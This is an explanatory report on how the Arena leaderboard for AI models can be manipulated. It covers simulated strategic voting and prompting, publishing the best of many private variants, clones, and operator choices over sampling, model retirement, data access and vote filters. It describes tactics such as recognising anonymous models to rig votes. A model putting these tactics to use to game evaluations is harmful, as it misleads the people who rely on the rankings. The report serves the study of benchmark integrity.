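Fleisig and colleagues tried both tactics and a third, strategic prompting, on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Strategic prompting is possible only where voters choose the questions.

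| Tactic | What the attacker adds | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, recalculating scores before each vote | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, using a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both | 45 places |

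Most models gained less than these best results. The slower form of strategic voting still moved 23 of the 55 models up more than ten places, and every model below second place could rise by at least one. The simple rule, which needs almost no computation, worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five compared with eight for the slower method. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

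In strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions of a kind the target handles unusually well and then votes honestly. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the simulation added battles in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with battles in Croatian. As few as 500 added battles could change a rank. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian questions, but the tactic doesn't depend on language. Choosing questions by whether they called for creativity, mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning raised models by up to 14 places.

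This tactic suits an insider particularly well because the attacker only has to know where the target model is strong, and a provider has extensive private test results that show this. The attacker doesn't have to recognise any model or cast a false vote. The tactic is also the hardest to tell apart from innocent behaviour, because enthusiastic employees might ask the same questions without intending to cheat.

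Strategic nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places, though one model jumped from 19th to fourth. The simulation assumed that each copy would do exactly as well as the original. Adding ten copies of somebody else's model to Arena's main leaderboard would be difficult, because the company's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the list to models that come from their original developers and are generally available to the public. An arena with looser entry rules would be more vulnerable to this tactic. Hays and colleagues studied the related tactic of entering copies of one's own model.

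New entries can also change the ranking of existing models when nobody is cheating. Fleisig and colleagues left out one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and re-ranked the rest. Some models moved by as many as four places. Part of this was noise from having fewer votes, since removing the same number of battles at random also shifted some ranks. But for several families, the effect was larger than random removal could produce.

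The combined gain of 45 places was exceptional, as only nine models rose more than ten places when the attacker used both nomination and prompting. Models were easiest to move when several others scored just above them. In the regression for strategic voting, the best predictor of how far a model could rise was the number of models within 50 points above it.

### Does a bigger arena help?

Leaderboards become harder to manipulate only in proportion to the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests on sets of votes from a quarter to twice the original size, letting the attacker rig about 10% of the votes each time. The attacker's gains stayed nearly the same, so with twice as many honest votes, the attacker needed about twice as many false ones. Attacks that used prompting and nomination became slightly easier as the set grew.

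Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the test set. If the number of votes needed keeps growing in proportion to the total, a gain that took 2,000 votes in the test would take about 100,000 on the text leaderboard. Arena's code and search leaderboards are much closer in size to the test set, so they are easier to move. The estimate for the text leaderboard is probably too high where many models have nearly equal scores, because a small change in score then moves a model several ranks.

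### Changing how votes count

A different scoring rule can remove much of the benefit of adding models. The harmonic version of the Borda count gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Under this rule, the ballots that gave A its victory in the five-voter election would give A 3.5 points and B about 3.67, so B would win. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru uses the harmonic version, and the same tactics seem to work far less well there.

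Fleisig and colleagues adapted this idea to arenas by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. A model ranked r in head-to-head results gets the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

where β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 all wins count equally, as they do now. At β = 0.75, the setting they judged best, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the correction prevents extreme jumps but not small ones. A full correction, with β = 1, was worse in both respects than the 0.75 setting: the average gain was 4.39 places and the largest was 12. Reweighting also changes the order of the honest ranking somewhat, which an operator would have to justify to the companies that lose places.

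They suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a thousand extra questions in Hungarian would have little effect. They worked out a version of the mathematics but did not test it. Countering strategic voting depends more on spotting suspicious voters, and the obvious filters are only partly effective. When Min and colleagues discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, based on existing scores, the target still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter.

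### Has anyone done it?

All these gains come from simulations on past votes. Fleisig and colleagues say they avoided manipulating the live rankings for ethical reasons, and the other teams also ran their attacks offline. Only the recognition step has been tested on answers from the real site in published work. Min and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30 answers from each of three models. These results make the attacks plausible, but they don't show that anyone could cast thousands of rigged votes without Arena noticing.

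In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. It said so in a paper by Huang and colleagues, which three members of Arena's team co-wrote. They had access to the full voting records and could judge this better than any outsider, but Arena also had a commercial interest in the ranking's reputation. No confirmed case has become public since.

The nearest thing to a real case is a post on a public forum, where a user claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script after betting on the ranking. Other users put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a script would not be enough to beat its defences and that an attacker might not notice that the site was ignoring the votes. Arena did not say in its reply whether it had caught this attack, and according to other users, the forum removed the post at Arena's request. Without the voting records, outsiders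 cannot tell whether the votes counted or the user was lucky with the bets.

The same user suspected that companies such as Google were doing this too. A Google employee replied that the company "100%" does not, because it would defeat the purpose of the arena. The denial has some value, since the employee made it publicly and a leak could prove it false. But one employee can't vouch for what thousands of colleagues do from their own accounts.

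Even if they vote honestly, a company's staff could cast a sizeable share of Arena's votes. Müller (2025), in *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?*, calculated that if half of a company's 2,000 employees voted once a day, they would cast more than 10% of the 2.7 million votes he attributed to Arena's first year. He also tested himself on answers from three models and matched 13 of 20 correctly, when chance would have given about three. From this informal test of one person, he concluded that employees could very likely recognise their own company's models, though he thought deliberate manipulation unlikely.

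If Arena drew evenly from 300 models, a thousand people each voting once a day would meet any one model about 2,400 times a year. That is three times the roughly 800 battles needed to raise the score of September's leader by 2 points with a 60% preference for it. Nobody has published figures on how often employees vote, so this calculation shows only what could happen. Müller suggested blocking votes from AI companies' internet addresses, which would remove casual votes from the office but not from home. Arena's published policy sets detailed conditions for listing models but has no rule about votes by providers' own staff.

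Betting gives both insiders and outsiders another reason to cheat. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, runs markets that pay out according to Arena's leaderboard. In its market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the company in first place wins, and any tie left after the earlier tiebreakers goes to the company whose name comes first in the alphabet. A difference in score far inside the margin of error can therefore decide who gets paid. Polymarket showed $1.88 million in trading on the single question of whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026.

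People can also inflate trading volume. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University had found signs of wash trading on Polymarket, in which the same person or group trades between related accounts to make the market look active. The researchers described their results as estimates. Even if much of the $1.88 million was wash trading, a successful bet could still be worth far more than the $440 classifier.

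People with inside knowledge of AI companies may also be using these markets. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Those bets required only advance knowledge of a date. Betting on a rank and then voting to bring it about would take much more work and leave evidence in Arena's records. Nobody has publicly shown that a provider's employee has done this.

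## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A provider can raise its rank on Arena through selective publication, without influencing any votes. It enters several unreleased versions of a model, known as private variants, under code names and waits for each to collect votes. It then releases the variant with the highest score and withdraws the rest, so readers see one score and don't know how many others there were. This can raise the published score even if every voter is honest and the variants are all equally good.

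### Why the best of several scores is too high

A die roll averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5. Arena scores are also partly luck, so testing several variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result in the same way.

Singh and colleagues prove this for any kind of random error. Suppose N variants get independent scores from the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that a single score is no higher than x. The chance that all N scores are no higher than x is F(x)^N. The expected highest score therefore exceeds the expected single score by

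∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

F(x) is a probability, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power makes it smaller. The difference is therefore positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary.

The size of the inflation depends on the standard error, which is the typical random error in one score. For n votes against equal opponents, the standard error of the strength R is 2/√n. One unit of R is about 174 points, so the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. With that many votes, the errors closely follow a bell curve, and the highest of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will therefore score about 14 points too high on average.

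| Equal variants tested | Expected best, in standard errors above the mean | Points gained with 3,000 votes each | Points gained with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Arena's current policy sets 1,000 votes as the minimum for a stable score, though it typically collects more. Singh and colleagues estimate that luck can add 17.7 points to the best score among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but their approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors, overestimates the gain for that many variants. Arena's simulation gave about 11 points, only a few points lower. Even 11 points would matter near the top of the table, where scores are close.

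### Private testing before Llama 4

Arena removes private variants from the battle records it publishes, so Singh and colleagues collected their own records. Between January and March 2025, their software took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena ignores votes when a response names the model, so these battles should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the software asked an easy follow-up question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

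Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They found ten from Google, seven from Amazon, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, which brought its total to 43. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they add that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

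These counts are approximate. A model's reply about who made it can be wrong, and some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Replies from another 14 private models did not identify a maker. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a major release, so Meta's lead over Google may not be typical. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on Arena, but the researchers published the code names and the models' replies so that providers could correct any errors.

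Private testing was common on the site. On its second anniversary, LMArena reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. They argue that Google could hardly have developed two leading models in a week, so it was probably testing several at once. That is plausible, but a company that was continuously improving its model could have produced the same sequence.

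Outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained, because they don't know what the 27 variants scored, how many votes each received or how different they were. If the variants had been equally good, with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added about 13 points to the highest score. But they may well have included models of different sizes, and Meta may have chosen among them for reasons other than the score.

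### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues could not see other companies' private scores, so they tried the tactic themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result was therefore not unusual. A provider that withdrew the lower-scoring copy would have kept the one that ranked four places higher by chance.

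They also entered two variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal tests, and both were candidates for release. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If they had been equally good, a gap that large would have occurred only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring variant was probably better at pleasing Arena's voters. However, Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes the two variants obtained, so the true difference may be smaller than 38 points.

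Two pairs of models are a small sample, but the researchers wanted to limit the demands on volunteers' time. They used simulations to estimate the gain from testing more variants. In the second version of their paper, a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20 variants.

The two figures can't both be right for the same group of variants. If testing 10 variants added 100 points, testing 20 would add about 120. The 50-point figure is better supported because the appendix explains the method behind it. The NeurIPS abstract gives neither figure. The estimated gain depends mainly on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ in quality, and they had no data on how much any company's real variants differ.

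### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. Singh and colleagues had called the testing of multiple variants an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, published them. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow providers to test several variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did so. So it was public that Arena tested unreleased models, but the rules had not stated that a provider could test many at once and choose among them.

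Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the charge that Arena turned smaller companies away, but it doesn't show that they all knew they could test many variants. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only after they contacted Arena in November 2024 about how rarely their model appeared in battles. Academic labs could be absent because they didn't know about the practice or because they have fewer models to test.

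Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, and complained that the researchers had left the intervals out. The second version of the paper includes them. Arena was right that the scores gave no reason to think the copies differed. But readers compare ranks, and a provider that can choose between two equally good copies will publish the one that scored higher by luck, even if the intervals overlap.

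Arena's strongest argument was that fresh votes remove this luck, because a released model keeps collecting votes from people who had no part in its selection. If the published score combines old and new votes, the expected gain from luck shrinks roughly in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For the best of 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain falls from 14 points to 7 after 3,000 new votes, and to about 1.4 after 27,000. If Arena discards the votes from private testing, the gain disappears at once.

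Fresh votes take time to arrive, though, and a model gets most of its publicity in its first days. Arena therefore promised to label some scores "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. The label would apply only if a provider had privately tested more than ten models at the same time, so a provider that tested three batches of ten, one after another, could have avoided it. If Arena kept 3,000 votes from private testing, the top score among 50 equally good variants would still have been about 9 points too high when Arena removed the label.

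By April 2026, Arena had broadened the rule. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applies the label "preliminary" to any model that a provider tested anonymously and then released, however many variants there were. This rule was still in Arena's policy in October 2026. The label stays until the model has enough fresh votes, but the policy does not specify how many are enough or whether Arena then discards the earlier votes. It also doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants the provider tested.

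Under the same policy, a provider receives an unreleased model's results privately and can withdraw the model at any time, whereas Arena will not stop testing a public model once testing has begun. LMArena says it publishes only the scores of released models because people can use those models and check the results themselves. That is a sensible reason not to rank unreleased models, but Arena could still publish the number of variants tested beside the released model's score.

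Singh and colleagues proposed full publication of results and a limit of three private variants at a time per provider. With 3,000 votes per variant, the expected gain from luck would be about 5 points, compared with 13 for Meta's 27 variants. The limit would have to cover the whole period before a release, since a provider could otherwise replace its three variants every few weeks.

### Luck and real differences

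The largest remaining disagreement is about variants that truly differ in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena argues that Singh and colleagues mixed up two effects. One is luck in the votes, which Arena accepts is a bias but considers tiny. The other is real differences in quality between variants, and Arena says that helping a provider find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, Arena also called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

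The two effects are easy to separate if both follow bell curves. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true, and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of σ_noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

σ_total = √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

The best of 50 measured scores will be about 2.25 × σ_total above their average. On average, a fraction σ_noise²/σ_total² of that lead is luck, and the rest is real. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ_noise is 6.3 points.

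| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

New votes remove the part of a provider's gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing a better model. When the variants differ more, the provider gains more by testing them, and a smaller share of the gain is luck. Testing many variants can therefore raise a provider's score by far more than 11 points, and the gain need not fade, as Singh and colleagues argue. But Arena is right that most of such a large gain would reflect a model that voters prefer.

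When a company publishes the best of many variants, only the part of the score gain that comes from luck is clearly inflation, but the real part may still mislead readers about the companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two providers. One had better models on average but submitted only one, while the other tested several privately and published the best. The provider with the weaker models came out ahead. Its published model could well be the better of the two, but its lead would reflect its access to testing more than its skill at building models.

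A variant can also win because it suits Arena's voters in particular. Suppose half the variation in the variants' true scores comes from general quality and half from habits that only these voters reward. Then about half of the 43-point advantage in the last row would not carry over to other uses. Nobody has measured this split for a company's private variants.

The closest evidence is the experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-like prompts more than doubled, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the prompts were a fixed set of 500 and that an AI model had judged the answers, so the result might not apply to live voting. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the experiment still suggests that a model can become much better at Arena-style questions without becoming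 more knowledgeable.

### Entering the same model more than once

A provider could also get several chances at a good score without private testing. It could release identical or nearly identical copies of a model, called clones, as separate public entries and let the highest-ranked copy attract the attention. Hays and colleagues studied this tactic, which is related to strategic nomination, in March 2026. In their analysis, every entry is public and nobody withdraws a score, so a rule against hiding results would not stop this tactic.

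They identify two effects of adding clones. The "lottery ticket" effect is the benefit of an extra chance at a high score, since each clone meets different voters and has its own luck. The "new competitor" effect arises because every entry adds battles that change the other models' scores. A strong clone takes wins from most models, possibly including the original, while a weak one gives them extra wins. This second effect can help or hurt the provider, but it shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow.

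Hays and colleagues prove that cloning a model benefits the provider when the model has a reasonable chance of winning some ranking the provider cares about, the provider isn't already sure to win it, and there are enough models and votes to keep the new-competitor effect small. The proof assumes that votes fit the Bradley-Terry method's assumptions exactly, so the weakness doesn't depend on strange or dishonest voting.

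A simple case shows how large the gain can be. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters k copies, its chance becomes

k / (k + 9)

Five copies raise it to 36%, and ten raise it to 53%.

Models on a real leaderboard differ in quality, so Hays and colleagues also ran simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the true ones, added up to five clones of a model and generated new votes. Some models rose at least seven places with a single clone. The gains were much larger in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations than in the main text ranking. Those three rankings had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Models whose scores were close to those of many others gained most, while the very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

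These results show what cloning could achieve, but they don't show that companies do it. Hays and colleagues cite no clones on the live site except those that Singh and colleagues entered as an experiment. A company could do something close to cloning without planning to exploit luck, for example by releasing several similar versions from the same training run.

### Making providers rank their own models

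An operator could try to detect and remove clones, but it often can't inspect a commercial model's parameters, and a provider could alter each copy slightly. Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a method that doesn't require the operator to know which models are clones. Each provider submits a ranking of its own models. The operator calculates scores from the votes as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its provider ranked above it.

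The two copies of Aya Vision 8B show why You-Rank-We-Rank works. Under the present system, the better copy would be listed at 1069, whichever it was. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, Cohere would have had to choose a favourite in advance. If the favourite scored 1069, it would keep that score, but if it scored 1052, the other copy would also be listed at 1052 despite scoring 1069. Cohere could not have known which copy would be luckier, so its best listed score would have averaged about 1060, the same as if it had entered only one.

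The remaining benefit comes from the new-competitor effect. Hays and colleagues put the limit on this benefit at a constant divided by √s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models, so quadrupling the votes per pair halves the limit. They measure the benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how many rankings a provider can expect to win and how much it values each. Their supporting proof adds a second term that shrinks as the number of models grows, so the full guarantee needs many models as well as many votes.

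The guarantee alone is of little use for Arena's smaller rankings, because with 30 votes per pair √s is only about 5.5, and the proof doesn't give a practical value for the constant. The simulations are more informative. In them, providers that ranked their models correctly gained almost nothing from cloning on average, and at most about two places.

The method also made the overall ranking more accurate, because providers' knowledge of their own models corrected some of the noise in the votes. The improvement held even when the providers' rankings contained a fair number of mistakes, but very poor rankings made the overall ranking less accurate than under the present system.

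A provider may also have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model. The closed model has no chance of leading the overall table, but the open-weight model might lead the open-weight ranking. If the company honestly puts the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open-weight model's score. The company would do better to put the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each ranking removes this incentive, although two models could then appear in a different order in different rankings.

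If the provider doesn't know which of its models is better, the operator could ignore the provider's ranking of any two models that the votes already clearly separate. The provider could also find out through private testing, which Hays and colleagues consider useful as long as the operator excludes the test votes from the public ranking. Excluding those votes would also remove the advantage a provider gets from publishing a variant that scored well in testing by luck.

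You-Rank-We-Rank has a weakness on a site where new models arrive continually. A provider could enter a clone, see its score and, if the score is low, enter another clone and rank it above the first. The first clone's score would not limit the second's, so the provider could repeat this until a clone scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open. An operator could make the tactic harder by not letting providers rank a new model above an older one until both had many votes, but that would also delay recognition for models that really are better.

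## What the operator of a ranking can change

The company that runs a ranking can influence it more directly than a provider seeking a higher rank, which has to work through voters, variants or clones. Arena decides how often each model appears in battles, when to retire it, which votes count and who receives the data. Any of these routine decisions can change a model's rank without anyone casting a false vote.

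### How often a model appears

Singh and colleagues estimated each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which it takes part, from battles their software collected in early 2025. The highest rate that any of a provider's models reached in a day was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

Peak daily rates overstate the usual differences between providers, though luck can't explain a tenfold gap. If a model has a 27% chance of appearing in each battle and there are 150 battles a day, then on about one day in thirty it will appear in at least 34% of them by luck. A provider with many models has more chances of such a day.

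Showing a model more often gives its provider more data and narrows the model's margin of error, but doesn't in itself raise its score. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a margin about three times as wide, so luck has more influence on its rank.

Arena's own researchers had proposed a rule in 2024 for choosing which pair of models to show next:

chance of showing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

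Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and V measures how much their results vary. The right-hand side is how much uncertainty one more battle would remove. With equal V, a pair with 100 battles would come up about eight times as often as a pair with 400. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for users, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This is plausible, but the practice also means that a disproportionate share of new votes goes to models that already have many votes.

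Arena has since corrected for part of the imbalance. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it has weighted each battle since July 2025 in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. In its policy, Arena describes the resulting scores as unbiased regardless of the sampling rates it sets. Reweighting stops the most common pairings from dominating the fit, but it can't supply missing votes, and Arena acknowledged that it widens the margins of error.

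### Retiring models

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in battles, and called them "silently deprecated". That label is too broad. Because 47 and 205 add up to nine more than 243, at least nine of the 205 must have been on Arena's list, though at least 158 were not.

Arena had stopped showing about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. If it had retired open models at the proprietary rate, about ten more of the 124 would have stayed, so the lack of notice is a stronger complaint than the bias.

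The rules for retiring models were also hard to check. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Many models were free to use on Arena, so it was unclear which prices counted.

Retiring a model can distort the scores because the Bradley-Terry method assumes that each model's strength stays the same, while Arena's questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English questions.

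Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with four simulated models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles used mainly one kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the early tasks but 20% on the later ones. When D left halfway through, the final order changed completely, with B and C ranked too high and A and D too low.

A simplified version shows how large the error can be. Suppose B and D meet equally often in each half, and each half contains only one kind of task. B wins 90% of their battles in the first half and 20% in the second, or 55% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If D leaves at halfway, B's record against it stays at 90%, a lead of 382 points. The error also affects other models' ratings, because a win over D now raises them less and a loss to D lowers them more. An operator that wanted to help B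 could retire D before the questions changed.

Retiring models can also break the chain of comparisons that links old models to new ones. If two groups of models have never been compared with each other, or one group has won every battle between them, no finite set of scores fits the results best. In a second simulation, with seven models and too few pairings, four models came out in the wrong order.

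Both simulations use invented numbers, so they don't show how far retiring models moved Arena's real rankings. Singh and colleagues did not find that Arena's records had split into separate groups. Arena also keeps past battles with retired models in its calculations, which helps link one generation of models to the next.

### Who receives the data

A provider that runs its own model for Arena sees every question users send to that model. Under the policy at the time of the study, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Testing more variants also brings in more questions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

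Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that the researchers had put the open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open. The data is unevenly distributed under either definition, since two companies received about as much as 124 open models combined.

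Old questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from about 197,000 conversations cut the total by a fifth on average.

The training experiment suggests that a provider doesn't need much of this data to benefit. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, each on about 166,000 examples. They compared these versions with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

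| Share of training examples from Arena | Approximate number | Win rate on ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 50,000 examples. Arena objects that a static test with an AI judge can't replace live voting, and the objection has some merit here. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's human rankings, but a correlation across many models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

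Arena has since produced stronger evidence itself. In October 2026, it reported that training on 5 million of its votes had raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard (Arena, 2026). The training also rewarded images for meeting written criteria, so the votes may not account for the whole gain, and the result may not carry over to text. Still, this was a live ranking with human voters, which answers much of Arena's objection to the earlier experiment. Arena can therefore affect who does well on its leaderboards by deciding who gets its data.

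### Which votes count

Arena limits how many times the most common questions can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also discards just under 4% of votes because the user tried to find out which model was answering, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These precautions are reasonable, and some of them protect against the vote rigging that researchers have simulated.

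The operator can also add votes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from private chats that it had turned into battles, and it gradually added such votes from the previous three months. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it added corrections for both.

Other changes are harder to assess. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, the day Arena announced the model's return to the site. Arena may have had a good reason, such as a change in the model during its absence, but the log entry doesn't include a reason or the scores before and after.

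*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public Arena dataset was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Trying every possible combination of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used a shortcut:

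1. They fitted the scores to all the votes and picked out the pairs of models with the smallest gaps.
2. For each vote, they estimated how much removing it would change the gap.
3. They removed the votes with the largest effect, up to a set limit, and fitted the scores again to check that the order had really changed.

The check takes under three minutes on a laptop. Its last step recalculates the scores exactly, so every reversal it reports is real, though it can miss others.

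Unexpected losses have the most influence on a model's score, because the fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. Suppose a model loses to an opponent rated 300 points lower, which it had an 85% chance of beating. That battle adds 0.85 to its predicted wins and nothing to its actual wins. If someone removes the battle, the model's score has to rise until its predicted wins from the remaining battles increase by 0.85. Removing a loss to an equal opponent would require an increase of only 0.5.

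Even so, for a model with 4,000 battles at roughly even odds, removing two such upsets adds only about 0.3 points. That won't change the order unless the two models are almost tied.

| Comparisons | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
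| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that this fragility doesn't require bad data or dishonest voters. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much less fragile. The paper suggests that the benchmark's quality may be the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them.

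These are worst cases, in which someone removes the votes that most affect the ranking. An honest operator filters votes for other reasons, but removes thousands of times as many. In the September 2026 table, discarding a random tenth of the votes would typically have shifted the gap between the top two models by about 1 point. That would rarely reverse a 2-point lead, but it could easily reorder models a fraction of a point apart. An operator could therefore choose which of two closely matched models ranked higher by trying several sensible filters and keeping the one whose result it preferred, without picking out individual votes.

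Arena reported that ranks changed minimally when it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, though models with few votes could move more.

Arena has even more discretion over its ranking of agents, because it chooses what to measure. In September 2026 it changed its score for how well agents respond to correction, so that they also earned credit for needing fewer corrections. Arena said the newest frontier models need fewer, which the old score had missed. In October it stopped measuring recovery from failed commands and began measuring how often commands fail, using an AI judge to identify the failures. Many models' scores shifted. Both changes make sense, and Arena explained them publicly, but the correction score now favours the newest models from some of the companies most likely to buy Arena's evaluations.

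### When ranked companies pay the ranker

The evidence shows that Arena can move ranks, and that outsiders would struggle to tell a biased decision from a practical one. It does not show that Arena favoured anyone on purpose. An operator that wanted only to please its visitors might also show famous models more often and retire old ones quickly. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems emerged gradually, as design choices and concessions to large providers accumulated.

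Arena also has a financial reason to keep large providers happy, since they buy its evaluations. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to rank all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It offered customers samples of the feedback data, so some of the access that Singh and colleagues worried about is now part of a paid product. It offers flexible pricing to open-weight developers and non-profit institutions.

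TechCrunch's description of a podcast interview with Arena's founders called the ranked companies Arena's "backers" and asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. It is, but the known financial tie is mainly through Arena's sales to them. *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M* (Wiggers, 2025) named four venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm as investors, but no developer of leading models.

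Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict since the 1970s, when they began charging bond issuers rather than the investors who read the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Faulty models were one cause, but issuers could also take their business to whichever agency offered the best rating.

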